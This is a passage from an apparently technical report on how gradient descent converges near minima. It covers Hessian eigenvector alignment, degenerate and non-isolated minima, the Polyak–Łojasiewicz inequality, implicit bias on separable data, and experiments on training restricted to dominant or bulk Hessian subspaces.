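The local part of this result is older. *Gradient Descent with Stochastic Subspaces via Persistence of Memory* (2026) describes it as well understood that, near the minimum of a strongly convex function, the gradient's direction converges to the Hessian eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The paper uses this fact in an algorithm that needs a stored vector aligned with the gradient. Once the gradient's direction stops changing, the algorithm no longer has to update that vector.

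The proof uses a theorem of Philip Hartman from 1960. Near the minimum, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates from the error δ to a vector z turns the nonlinear flow into an exactly linear one. Each coordinate of z then decays at its own rate, as on a quadratic bowl, and the direction of z settles on the flattest eigenvector. The derivative of the change of coordinates at the minimum is the identity matrix, so δ and z point in nearly the same direction close to the minimum, and the direction of δ settles on the same eigenvector.

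The exceptions are starting points with z₁ = 0, which have no error along the flattest direction. They form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space, so they have zero volume. The starting points of paths that end at a saddle also form a set of zero volume. Tracing these sets backwards along the flow keeps their volume at zero, which extends the result from the neighbourhood of each minimum to the whole space.

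Bégout and colleagues also follow whole regions of starting points near a minimum. They define a valley around the talweg, or valley floor, as the set of points where the gradient is an eigenvector of the Hessian up to a chosen relative error. However small that error, the fraction of the region's volume inside the valley tends to 1 over time.

### How the bent floor slows the alignment

The theorem also gives a rate, under a further condition called non-resonance, which says roughly that no eigenvalue is a sum of whole-number multiples of the others. If the function is smooth enough, the angle between the error and the flattest direction shrinks at least as fast as

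$$e^{-(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\tau} + e^{-\lambda_1\tau}$$

up to constants, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two smallest eigenvalues. The first term is the quadratic result, and the second is the effect of the bent valley floor.

The two-parameter example from the start of the report, ½λ₁x₁² + ½λ₂x₂² + a·x₁²x₂, shows where the second term comes from. Its gradient flow is

$$\dot x_1 = -\lambda_1 x_1 - 2a\,x_1x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -\lambda_2 x_2 - a\,x_1^2$$

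Close to the minimum the product x₁x₂ is negligible, so x₁ decays as Ce^(−λ₁τ) for some constant C. In the second equation, −ax₁² then acts as a push that decays as e^(−2λ₁τ). If λ₂ is more than 2λ₁, the push outlasts the natural decay of x₂, and the solution at late times is

$$x_2 \approx -\frac{a}{\lambda_2-2\lambda_1}\,x_1^2$$

The parameters follow a parabola toward the minimum. The ratio x₂/x₁ is proportional to x₁, so the angle can shrink no faster than x₁, the error along the low-curvature direction.

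The same parabola illustrates Hartman's change of coordinates. Up to higher-order terms, the combination

$$z_2 = x_2 + \frac{a}{\lambda_2-2\lambda_1}\,x_1^2$$

decays as e^(−λ₂τ), as if the floor were straight. The formula breaks down when λ₂ = 2λ₁, which is the kind of coincidence that the non-resonance condition excludes. The direction still converges in that case, because the first part of the theorem doesn't need the condition.

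With λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 10, a = 1 and both errors starting at 0.1, the error across the valley is 0.17 per cent of the error along it by τ = 2. Without the extra term it would be about 0.0000015 per cent. The extra term makes the path align with the flattest direction much more slowly, but for practical purposes both paths already point that way, because the effect of the bend is proportional to the distance left. The bend matters more when the parameters are still far from the minimum or the floor bends sharply.

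The path also differs slightly from the talweg. In this example the path approaches x₂ = −0.125x₁², while the talweg is close to x₂ = −0.122x₁². The two curves are tangent at the minimum, which is all the theorem requires.

Gradient descent with finite steps behaves in the same way if the learning rate is below 1/L, where L bounds the curvature everywhere. The two rates become

$$\left(\frac{1-\eta\lambda_2}{1-\eta\lambda_1}\right)^t \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\eta\lambda_1)^t$$

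With η = 0.05 in the example, the formula for a straight floor predicts that the angle shrinks by 47 per cent per step, but because the floor bends, it shrinks by only 5 per cent. On a quadratic, gradient descent multiplies the error by I − ηH at each step. This is the power method, which finds a matrix's top eigenvector by repeated multiplication. At the learning rate 2/(λ_min + λ_max), the eigenvalues of I − ηH for the flattest and sharpest directions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the error's direction ends up alternating for ever between two mixtures of those directions.

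### When the two smallest eigenvalues are close

The error takes a time of order 1/(λ₂ − λ₁) to align with a single direction, so when the two smallest eigenvalues are nearly equal, it almost vanishes before it aligns, as it did with eigenvalues of 0.001 and 0.0011. The table shows how quickly this gets worse as the two eigenvalues get closer, for a quadratic loss with equal starting errors. The waiting time is how long the error along the second-flattest direction takes to fall to 1 per cent of the error along the flattest.

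| λ₂/λ₁ | Waiting time, in units of 1/λ₁ | Flattest error left by then, as a fraction of its start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 46 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1.01 | 461 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |

Ordinary double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, so rounding error would usually hide the last two cases.

Apart from zeros, the Hessian eigenvalues of trained networks seem to be rarely exactly equal. *Appearance of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning* (2021) measured the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues in several trained networks. With the zero eigenvalues removed, the gaps followed the same statistics as those of large random symmetric matrices.

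*Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) explains that neighbouring eigenvalues of such matrices "repel" each other, so very small gaps are unlikely. Under the standard formula, the probability that a gap is less than a tenth of the average is about 0.8 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for independent eigenvalues.

The measurements in *Appearance of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning* therefore support the assumption of distinct eigenvalues, but distinct eigenvalues can still be close together. Repulsion keeps most gaps near the average, and the average shrinks as more eigenvalues fall in the same range. In the power-law example with 10,000 directions and curvatures 1/i, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0001 and the gap to the next is 0.00000001. The waiting time is then about 460 million, and the loss is effectively zero long before that.

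Crowded eigenvalues affect the predicted pace much less than the predicted direction. In Couto and colleagues' linear network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, the two smallest non-zero eigenvalues would both be close to 1 and typically about 0.0005 apart, so no run could last long enough for the error to line up with one of them. The loss would still fall at close to the rate exp(−2λ_min τ), because the error along a whole group of directions shrinks at nearly the slowest rate. With more inputs than hidden units, N_i − N_h eigenvalues equal ‖W₂‖² exactly, and there is no single flattest direction. A loss curve with the predicted slope is therefore evidence for the predicted pace, but it is not evidence that the error has lined up with one direction.

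### Which networks the theorem covers

The claim can hold for a non-convex loss, but the theorem's other assumptions exclude many networks, including the linear student. The student's minima form a connected set with zero curvature along it, because doubling W₁ and halving W₂ leaves every output unchanged. The same rescaling preserves the outputs of ReLU networks. For linear networks with one hidden layer, *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks* (2020) shows that the Hessian can still bound the local rate if the only zero-curvature directions run along the set of minima.

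The student with the error function comes closer to meeting the assumptions. Its full-rank Hessian makes the teacher's weights a strict minimum, so the local result applies there if the eigenvalues are distinct. The global result does not apply, because when the output weights are all zero, the hidden weights can grow without limit while the loss stays the same. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights would fix this but would also move the minimum.

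Such a student would hardly reach even the limit that the local result describes. With 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, it has 10,100 parameters, and about 10,000 of its Hessian eigenvalues are near zero, most of them below about 0.001. The average gap between neighboring eigenvalues in that group is then around 10⁻⁷. With a learning rate near 1, close to the largest stable value, it would take something like ten million steps or more for the flattest direction to dominate the error.

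## Losses whose flattest direction has zero curvature

The alignment theorem assumes that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues at a minimum, which does not hold for networks with redundant parameters. A zero eigenvalue may not slow gradient descent at all, or it may make the loss fall much more slowly than exponentially. Three losses with one or two parameters show the difference: the product loss ½(xy − 1)², the quartic loss ¼x⁴ and the exponential loss e^(−w).

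### A curve of minima

The product loss is the squared error of the smallest two-layer linear network, with one input, one hidden unit, weights x and y, and a target of 1. Every point with xy = 1 is a minimum, so the minima form a curve. If r = xy − 1 is the error, the gradient is (ry, rx) and the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} y^2 & 2xy-1\\ 2xy-1 & x^2\end{pmatrix}$$

At the minimum (1, 1), all four entries of the Hessian are 1. Its eigenvalues are 2, along the direction that raises both weights equally, and 0, along the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The direction with eigenvalue 0 is tangent to the curve of minima, where there is no error to remove. The eigenvalue 2 therefore determines the convergence rate, and near (1, 1) gradient flow shrinks the loss as e^(−4τ).

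Under gradient flow, x² and y² change at the same rate, so x² − y² keeps its starting value, which determines the minimum a path reaches. The non-zero eigenvalue at that minimum is x² + y². For example, gradient flow from (2, 0.4) ends near (2.02, 0.49), where the eigenvalue is 4.3, compared with 2 at (1, 1).

Before training has converged, a harmless direction can look like a slow one in the Hessian. At (0.9, 0.9) the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1.43 and 0.19. An eigenvalue of 0.19 would suggest an error that gradient descent removes slowly, but the gradient has no component in that direction. The Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the second derivatives of the output, has eigenvalues 1.62 and 0 there. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) gives the general rule that if a continuous change of the parameters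 leaves a network's outputs the same, the Gauss–Newton matrix has a zero eigenvalue along it everywhere, while the Hessian is certain to have one only where the gradient is zero.

### A minimum that rises with the fourth power

The quartic loss ¼x⁴ has a single minimum, at x = 0, and its second derivative there is zero. The quadratic model around that minimum is a constant, so it predicts no gradient and no progress. The true gradient is x³, and solving dx/dτ = −x³ gives

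$$x^2 = \frac{1}{2\tau + 1/x_0^2}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{4\,(2\tau+1/x_0^2)^2} \approx \frac{1}{16\tau^2}$$

The curvature at the current point is 3x², which approaches 3/(2τ). It keeps falling as x nears the minimum, so the loss falls as a power of time even with only one direction. In linear regression, a power law required many directions with different curvatures.

Adding an ordinary direction gives the loss ½y² + ¼x⁴. If both errors start at 1, the quartic direction accounts for more than 99.999 per cent of the loss by τ = 10. The flattest direction still comes to dominate, but no eigenvalue at the minimum gives the pace of descent. Newton's method is also slower here. It reaches the minimum of a quadratic in one step, but on the quartic loss each step only multiplies x by ⅔.

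The loss falls more slowly when it grows as a higher power of the distance from the minimum. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) says a direction has order k if the loss along it grows as the distance to the power 2k, so an ordinary bowl has order 1 and the quartic loss has order 2. Solving the same equation for any k above 1 shows that the loss falls as τ^(−k/(k−1)). The power is −2 for order 2, −1.5 for order 3 and −1.25 for order 5, and it approaches −1 as k grows.

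### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

Both the product loss and the quartic loss have a zero eigenvalue at the minimum. They differ in how large the gradient is compared with the loss that remains. A loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality near a minimum if, for some constant μ above zero and all nearby points,

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,\bigl(L(\theta)-L^*\bigr)$$

where L* is the loss at the minimum. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so

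$$\frac{d}{d\tau}(L-L^*) = -\|\nabla L\|^2 \le -2\mu\,(L-L^*) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L(\tau)-L^* \le e^{-2\mu\tau}\,\bigl(L(0)-L^*\bigr)$$

The same argument works for finite steps. If β bounds the curvature and the learning rate is 1/β, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β), which is at least μ/β times the excess loss.

On a quadratic bowl, the largest possible μ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, λ_min, because ½Σλᵢ²cᵢ² is at least λ_min times ½Σλᵢcᵢ². For losses that are not quadratic, μ plays the role of that eigenvalue. A loss satisfies the inequality in a region if half the squared gradient divided by the excess loss stays above some positive constant there. For the product loss this ratio is x² + y², which is 2 at (1, 1). For the quartic loss it is 2x², which goes to zero at the minimum, and for the exponential loss it is ½e^(−w), which goes to zero as w grows.

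The table gives the loss under gradient flow.

| τ | Product loss, from (0.5, 0.5) | Quartic loss, from x = 1 | Exponential loss, from w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.0006 | 0.09 |
| 100 | about 10⁻¹⁷³ | 0.000006 | 0.01 |

Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, compared the inequality with three other conditions that researchers use when minima form a continuous set:

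- The error bound requires the gradient's length to be at least μ times the distance to the nearest minimum.
- Quadratic growth requires the excess loss to be at least μ/2 times the square of that distance.
- The Morse–Bott property requires the minima to form a smooth surface, and every zero-curvature direction at a minimum to run along it.

They proved that for a loss with continuous second derivatives, if one of the four conditions holds near a minimum, the others do too, perhaps in a smaller neighbourhood and with a very slightly smaller μ. By the Morse–Bott property, zero eigenvalues are harmless if there are exactly as many of them as the set of minima has dimensions. The product loss meets this condition because it has one zero eigenvalue and a one-dimensional curve of minima. The quartic loss doesn't, because it also has one zero eigenvalue but its minimum is an isolated point, which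 has dimension zero.

The equivalence requires second derivatives. Rebjock and Boumal give a once-differentiable function that satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality even though its minima form a cross. The loss of a ReLU network on a finite data set has kinks where a unit switches on or off, so the equivalence theorem doesn't apply at those points.

Their survey of earlier work also reports that gradient descent can converge exponentially only if the inequality holds, and that no method beats gradient descent on every loss that satisfies the inequality everywhere. The speed-up that momentum gives on a quadratic bowl therefore requires more structure than the inequality provides.

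### A unit the network does not need

Over-parameterised regression often meets these conditions. Suppose a network with m parameters fits its targets exactly, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its parameters. Rebjock and Boumal show that if J has the same rank r everywhere near the solutions, then the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension m − r and the Morse–Bott property holds. The property can fail where the rank drops.

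Changing the target of the product loss from 1 to 0 gives ½(xy)², whose minima are the two axes. The output's derivative, (y, x), has rank 1 everywhere on the axes except at the origin, where it is zero and so is the whole Hessian. Along the line x = y the loss is ½x⁴, and under gradient flow it falls only as 1/(8τ²). This slow convergence arises because the network has a hidden unit that it doesn't need to fit a target of zero.

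With a target of s and c for the constant x² − y², the non-zero curvature at the minimum that gradient flow reaches is

$$\sqrt{c^2+4s^2}$$

This is 2 for s = 1 and c = 0. For s = 0.001 and c = 0 it is 0.002, so the loss would look quartic until τ was in the hundreds and fall exponentially afterwards. There is therefore no sharp boundary between harmless and harmful cases. When s is zero, only starting points with x² = y² lead to the origin. But weight decay, a penalty of ½γ(x² + y²), makes c shrink as e^(−2γτ), so it pulls an unneeded unit towards the degenerate point during training.

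### Losses with no minimum

The exponential loss e^(−w) keeps falling as w grows and never reaches zero. The size of its slope and its curvature both equal the loss. Gradient flow gives

$$e^{w} = \tau + e^{w_0}, \qquad L = \frac{d^2L}{dw^2} = \frac{1}{\tau+e^{w_0}}$$

The loss and the curvature both fall as 1/τ, while w grows as log τ. Each tenfold drop in the loss takes about ten times as long as the one before and moves w by only 2.3. The minimum of the local quadratic model is always exactly one unit ahead of w, at half the current loss, so it moves forward as w does.

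Adding a small weight decay term, ½γw² with γ = 0.0001, creates a minimum near w = 7.2, where the curvature is about 0.0008. The loss follows the 1/τ curve until τ is around a thousand and then approaches its lowest value exponentially.

Classifiers can have the same problem. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. For a linear classifier with two classes, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−u)), where the margin u is positive if the classification is correct. For large u, this is very nearly e^(−u). If the data are linearly separable, some weight vector gives every training example a positive margin. Doubling that vector doubles every margin and lowers every term of the loss, so no finite weights minimise it.

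Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go. With a fixed learning rate below the stability limit, and from any starting point,

$$w(t) = \hat w\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder ρ stays bounded for almost every data set. An example with margin m under ŵ contributes roughly t^(−m) to the loss. The hardest examples, with m = 1, contribute 1/t, and all the others fade faster, so the total falls as 1/t.

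The direction of the weights converges far more slowly than the loss. The component along ŵ grows only as log t while the remainder stays bounded, so the error in the direction shrinks as 1/log t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of 1,000 while the error in the direction only halves. Soudry and colleagues offer this as a reason why test accuracy can keep improving long after a model classifies every training example correctly. Other optimisers, such as Adam, can lead to a different direction.

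The softmax model that Gur-Ari and colleagues solved has two classes, d input features and 2d weights. All the examples of a class sit at a single point, and the two points are at right angles. The Hessian has two non-zero eigenvalues, both equal to 1/(ηt) late in training, and 2d − 2 that are exactly zero. The gradient also falls as 1/t and never has a component along the zero directions. For both classes the problem reduces to the exponential loss, so progress slows because the only two curved directions keep flattening. When Gur-Ari and colleagues added bias terms, the two eigenvalues separated and the gradient turned towards the direction of the smaller one, as version (c) of the claim predicts among directions with non-zero curvature.

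They also tracked the largest Hessian eigenvalue of a fully connected network on MNIST and of a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) on CIFAR-10. In both networks, the eigenvalue grew, stayed large and then declined. The curves were too rough to establish a 1/t law.

Some classification problems have a finite minimum. This can happen when classes overlap, so that similar inputs carry different labels, because larger weights then raise the loss on the misclassified examples. Text has such overlap, since the same word has many possible successors. But in a bigram model trained with cross-entropy, the weight for a pair of words that never occurs in the data would still decrease without limit, so the loss would have no finite minimum.

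### Zero eigenvalues in trained networks

In 2016 and 2017, Levent Sagun and collaborators computed the Hessian spectra of networks small enough for exact calculation, trained on MNIST and on mixtures of Gaussian clusters. Arjevani (2026) recounts in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that most eigenvalues were close to zero, and that the few large ones increased in number with the number of classes. The pattern held after a switch from cross-entropy to squared loss and after an increase in the spread of the clusters.

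Sagun's group explained some of the many Hessian eigenvalues near zero by a limit that also holds in linear regression, that n examples give curvature to at most n directions. Arjevani objects that many eigenvalues remain near zero when examples far outnumber parameters, and even for the expected loss over unlimited data, where this limit no longer applies.

Arjevani attributes the many near-zero eigenvalues to symmetry. Slightly changing the network, the data or the way of measuring distance between parameters gives a reference problem whose Hessian has exact symmetries, which force many eigenvalues to be zero or equal. Eigenvalues that are equal there differ slightly in the original problem. For a mixture of 15 Gaussians, all but 29 eigenvalues at the reference minimum are zero or close to it. In a regression problem that Arjevani also analyses, some groups of eigenvalues are close to zero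 but positive, so gradient descent would converge slowly along the corresponding directions, as it does wherever curvature is small and positive.

Kühn and Rosenow also start from symmetry, but from that of a linear network. In a two-layer linear network with N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs, multiplying the first layer by an invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the function unchanged, which accounts for N² zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. They gradually changed the linear activation into a ReLU by raising a parameter ε from 0 to 1, and tracked the Hessian at the minimum of a student-teacher problem with N = 20 and C = 3. Of the 400 zero eigenvalues, the 20 that come from rescaling a unit's weights stayed at zero. Nearly all the others grew as ε² but were still small at ε = 1, where 63 of the 460 eigenvalues were large, 20 were zero and 377 were small and positive.

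Kühn and Rosenow then tested a network with 410,880 parameters and 53 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Removing its hidden ReLUs gave a linear comparison model with 900 curved directions. The first 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors of the trained network covered 95 per cent of the span of those 900 directions, so the remaining 406,000 or so lie almost entirely in the space that is flat for the linear model. They had rescaled the inputs to separate the effect of low data variance from that of symmetry. With the original variances, the boundary was blurred. The network had also not reached an exact critical point, and away from such a point Hessian eigenvalues along symmetries need not be zero, as the point (0.9, 0.9) illustrates.

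If these accounts are right, most of the near-zero curvatures come from exact symmetries, which are harmless, and from broken ones, whose small positive curvature makes convergence slow but still exponential. The accounts don't rule out directions of higher order, which would add a power-law tail. Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, developed a test for these. It finds a flat direction of a trained network, moves the parameters a distance t along it and measures how fast the curvature grows. *Dead Directions* (2026) proves that the curvature grows as t^(2(k−1)) along a direction of order k. The curvature therefore stays constant along an ordinary direction (k = 1), while along a harmless one it stays near zero.

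Higher order typically comes from a dead unit, one whose incoming and outgoing weights have both shrunk to zero, like the hidden unit with target zero. Increasing both sets of weights in proportion to t changes the output in proportion to t² for a ReLU and t³ for a squared ReLU, so the orders are 2 and 3. For a deep linear network, the order is the number of layers.

Shirodkar checked these predictions on networks built or trained to contain such directions, and measured orders of 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07 for linear networks with three, four and five layers. The vision transformer DINOv2, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, had no dead units in any of its 12 blocks, and its flat directions were symmetries. A six-block vision transformer trained from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes with weight decay did have degenerate directions, between 2 and 100 of them depending on the activation and the strength of the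 decay. Their orders were 3.00 with squared ReLU and about 2.0 with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

The optimiser also matters. On a small network with noisy targets, stochastic gradient descent left dead units at every noise level. AdamW, a variant of Adam common in language-model training, left none at any nonzero noise level, because the spare units fitted the noise.

The test can't always distinguish a harmless zero-curvature direction from one of order 2, as the product loss shows. A straight step from (1, 1) along the zero-curvature direction leaves the curve of minima, because the curve bends, and the curvature along the line grows as t². This direction is harmless, but the curvature grows in exactly the same way from the origin of ½(xy)² along x = y, which is a direction of order 2. Shirodkar noticed this for rotations inside attention layers and separates the cases by size, since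 the harmless curvature was around a millionth of an ordinary direction's. This isn't guaranteed to work, because the curvatures in the two toy losses are the same size.

Shirodkar's orders describe the shape of the loss but don't show how much of the late loss lay along the degenerate directions, so it is still unclear whether such directions slow real training runs. The large language model's spectrum, discussed later, has a long tail of small eigenvalues, which are a more direct candidate for the cause of a slow phase.

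### Gradient noise along a degenerate direction

On an ordinary bowl, gradient noise keeps the parameters some distance from the minimum. Along a degenerate direction the noise itself can fade. Suppose a model w²x is fitted to targets that are pure noise ξ with variance σ², and the inputs x have variance 1. The loss is ½w⁴ plus a constant, and the gradient on a single example is

$$2w\,(w^2x^2 - \xi x)$$

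The factor 2w multiplies both the signal and the noise, so both vanish at w = 0. For models that are linear in the data, *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* derives a general version in which the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian near a critical point.

In this example, noise eventually speeds up the approach to the minimum. Close to zero, each step multiplies w by about 1 + 2ηξx. These random factors shrink a typical w, because a 10 per cent rise doesn't undo a 10 per cent fall. They shrink it by a fraction of about 2η²σ² per step, whereas the gradient alone shrinks it by a fraction 1/(2t) at step t. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the noise has the larger effect after about 2,500 steps, and w then declines exponentially rather than as a power law.

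Parameters can also get stuck on a line of minima. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports simulations on two-parameter losses with such a line, where one point is more degenerate than the rest. When the loss was quadratic across the line, noise pushed the parameters off it and the slope there moved them slightly along it. They zigzagged towards the more degenerate point, slowing as they approached. When the loss was also degenerate across the line, there was no noise to push the parameters off it, and their distance from the point stayed constant.

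Large steps can cause a similar drift without noise. *On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) uses the loss x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴. The minima form the line x₂ = 0 and all have the same Hessian, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. While x₂ is still jumping from side to side, the second term has a slope that moves x₁ toward 0. If the step length shrinks slowly enough, gradient descent ends at the origin.

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) calculated the gradient noise throughout the training of deep linear networks. These networks learn the target's components one after another, strongest first, and with two balanced layers each component follows the same equation as the product xy with x = y. When the targets contain no noise, the gradient noise along a component peaks before the network has fully learned it and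 then fades to zero. In their experiments, noise delayed the learning of components without changing the order. When the targets are noisy, the gradient noise does not fade, and the parameters end up spread around the solution. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that models of training that assume quadratic minima miss such effects.

### Slow descent without a degenerate minimum

Motion along nearly flat directions can arise far from any minimum. Kurchan and Laloux (1995), in *Phase space geometry and slow dynamics*, studied gradient flow on the energy of physical systems with very many variables. Writing g for the gradient, dL/dτ equals −‖g‖², and differentiating again gives the average curvature along the direction of motion:

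$$\frac{g^\top H g}{g^\top g} = -\frac12\,\frac{d^2L/d\tau^2}{dL/d\tau}$$

If the loss falls as e^(−2λτ) towards a constant, the right side is λ. If it falls as τ^(−a), the right side is (a + 1)/(2τ), which goes to zero. This gives 3/(2τ) for the quartic loss and 1/τ for the exponential one, matching the earlier results. So on any smooth landscape, gradient flow whose loss falls more slowly than exponentially must move in directions whose average curvature tends to zero. Positive and negative curvatures can cancel in this average. The relation also fails with finite steps or noise, because they add motion across the sharp directions, where networks trained on random batches have most of their gradient.

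Kurchan and Laloux attribute the flatness to the geometry of high dimensions. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its boundary, so a random starting point is almost on the ridge between two basins of attraction, and almost on the ridges between ridges. Gradient flow that starts exactly on a ridge ends at a saddle, and flow that starts near a ridge slows down beside the saddle before moving on. Along the way, the Hessian has many positive eigenvalues and a tail of slightly negative ones that slowly disappears. This slowdown happens without noise or barriers to cross. They showed this for a cooling magnet and two models of disordered magnets. It is uncertain whether the explanation carries over to neural networks, and Arjevani notes that researchers have criticised some of the assumptions behind treating networks as glassy systems.

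Gradient flow needs a rescaled time τ of at least d²/ΔL to move the parameters a distance d while the loss falls by ΔL, whatever the curvature along the way. If the loss can fall by only 0.01 more and the solution is 10 units away, reaching it takes τ of at least 10,000.

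## Training with only the sharpest directions, or without them

Networks trained on random batches seem to contradict the claim outright. Version (c) predicts that the gradient turns towards low curvature, but Gur-Ari and colleagues found that it turns towards the sharpest directions within a few dozen steps. For a problem with k classes, they split the parameter space at each point into two parts. The dominant subspace is the span of the top k Hessian eigenvectors, and the bulk subspace is everything orthogonal to it. They then measured the share of the squared gradient in the dominant subspace,

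$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{\|P_k\, g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

where g is the gradient and P_k projects a vector onto the dominant subspace. They trained on batches of 64 examples but computed g and the Hessian on the whole training set. In a fully connected network on MNIST, the 20 sharpest directions held 20 per cent of the squared gradient before training. After 50 steps they held 94 per cent, almost all of it in the top ten. The share also rose close to 1 in a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

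For a wider range of settings they used a measure that needs less computation, the cosine of the angle between g and Hg. It averaged between 0.86 and 0.99 late in training, including in runs with Adam, with random labels and on a regression task. This is weaker evidence, because the cosine is 1 for any eigenvector with positive curvature, even if that curvature is very small.

The dominant subspace also changed little after about the first hundred steps, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept rotating. The dimension of the dominant subspace depends on the labels. When Gur-Ari and colleagues relabelled the MNIST digits as odd or even, only two large eigenvalues remained. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026) traces this dependence to the gradients of the separate classes. With k classes, if g is the full gradient and g_c is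 the gradient on the examples of class c alone, the differences g_c − g span nearly the same space as the top k − 1 Hessian eigenvectors.

To first order, a step of −ηg lowers the loss by η‖g‖². If nearly all of ‖g‖² lies in the dominant subspace, a step that keeps only that part should lower the loss by nearly as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen in a tiny subspace. They rejected the argument that the gradient should drift into the bulk, citing exactly flat directions and higher-order terms. Neither reason involves the random batches they trained on, which later experiments identified as the cause of the gradient staying in the dominant subspace.

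### Keeping one part of each step

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the suggestion by training with projected steps. They used three tasks:

- a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, with k = 10
- a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with k = 10
- a two-layer transformer on 1,000 sentences from SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with k = 2

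They trained with squared loss, batches of 50 and learning rates small enough for the loss to fall almost steadily. Their measure of alignment was χ = ‖P_k g‖/‖g‖, the square root of f_top. Once a moving average of χ passed 0.95, which puts about 90 per cent of the squared gradient in the dominant subspace, they switched to one of two modified updates. One keeps only the dominant part of each step and the other keeps only the bulk part:

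$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta P_k g_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta (I-P_k)\, g_t$$

Here g_t is the gradient on the current batch. They recomputed the dominant subspace at every step.

Dominant-only training stopped making progress on all three tasks, and over a long run its loss rose slowly. Bulk-only training reduced the loss as well as ordinary training did, although it discarded most of every step. Dominant-only training also barely moved the weights from the switching point, while the other two methods moved them away at similar speeds.

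The stall did not depend on training being nearly finished, since at the switch the convolutional network had a training accuracy of about 53 per cent and the transformer about 69 per cent. Dominant-only training also stalled with cross-entropy loss and with two other image networks, VGG11 and ResNet8. Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, repeated the comparison for distributed training, in which four workers each take five steps on their own data and then average their weights. Training stalled when they kept only the dominant part of the averaged step, and closely tracked the ordinary run when they kept only the bulk part.

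Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues reported an early hint of this in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (2018). They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for four epochs, then continued with steps along the top eigenvector alone, which raised the loss. Removing that direction from each step instead gave about the same loss as ordinary training.

They also measured the average change in loss after a step along only the sharpest direction. Half the usual step lowered the loss by about 2 per cent, while twice the usual step raised it by 2.1 per cent and four times raised it by 11.1 per cent. The usual step was therefore about as long as the curvature allowed, and often carried the parameters across the valley to the opposite wall.

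### Batch noise causes the alignment

Song and colleagues found the cause by changing the batch size mid-run. At step 20,000 they switched the fully connected network from batches of 50 to the full data set. The alignment χ dropped from near 1 to near 0 almost at once, while the loss and the top eigenvalues continued smoothly. Switching from the full data set to small batches returned χ to near 1 just as quickly.

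When they trained on the full data set from the start, with the same small learning rates, χ settled near 0 on all three tasks. So the gradient does drift into the bulk when it is computed exactly, as predicted by the argument that Gur-Ari and colleagues rejected. The full-batch and small-batch runs still followed nearly the same path, and the distance between their weights was far smaller than the distance either had travelled from the start. Batch sizes between 50 and 5,000 gave similar loss curves, but smaller batches gave more alignment.

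The noise needs to push the parameters only slightly off the valley floor to produce a large gradient, because the gradient along a sharp direction is the displacement times a large curvature. The noise is also strongest in the sharp directions. Dimlioglu and colleagues cite measurements in which the variance of the gradient noise along an eigenvector grows roughly as a power of its eigenvalue, with an exponent between 1 and 2.

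The link between the dominant subspace and the class gradients suggests one reason for this. A random batch rarely contains the classes in exactly the right proportions. If class c makes up a fraction q_c of the batch instead of its true fraction p_c, the error in the gradient is

$$\sum_c (q_c-p_c)\,g_c = \sum_c (q_c-p_c)(g_c-g)$$

The two sides are equal because the deviations q_c − p_c sum to zero. This part of the noise therefore lies in the span of the differences g_c − g, which is nearly the same as the dominant subspace.

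### A valley with noisy gradients

Song and colleagues reproduced the alignment with a loss of two parameters,

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12\,(1000x^2+y^2)$$

which is the average of L + 100xy and L − 100xy. Stochastic gradient descent picks one of these two at random for each step, so they act as batches of one example. The curvature is 1,000 along x and 1 along y. With η = 0.0001, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t \mp 0.01\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.9999\,y_t \mp 0.01\,x_t$$

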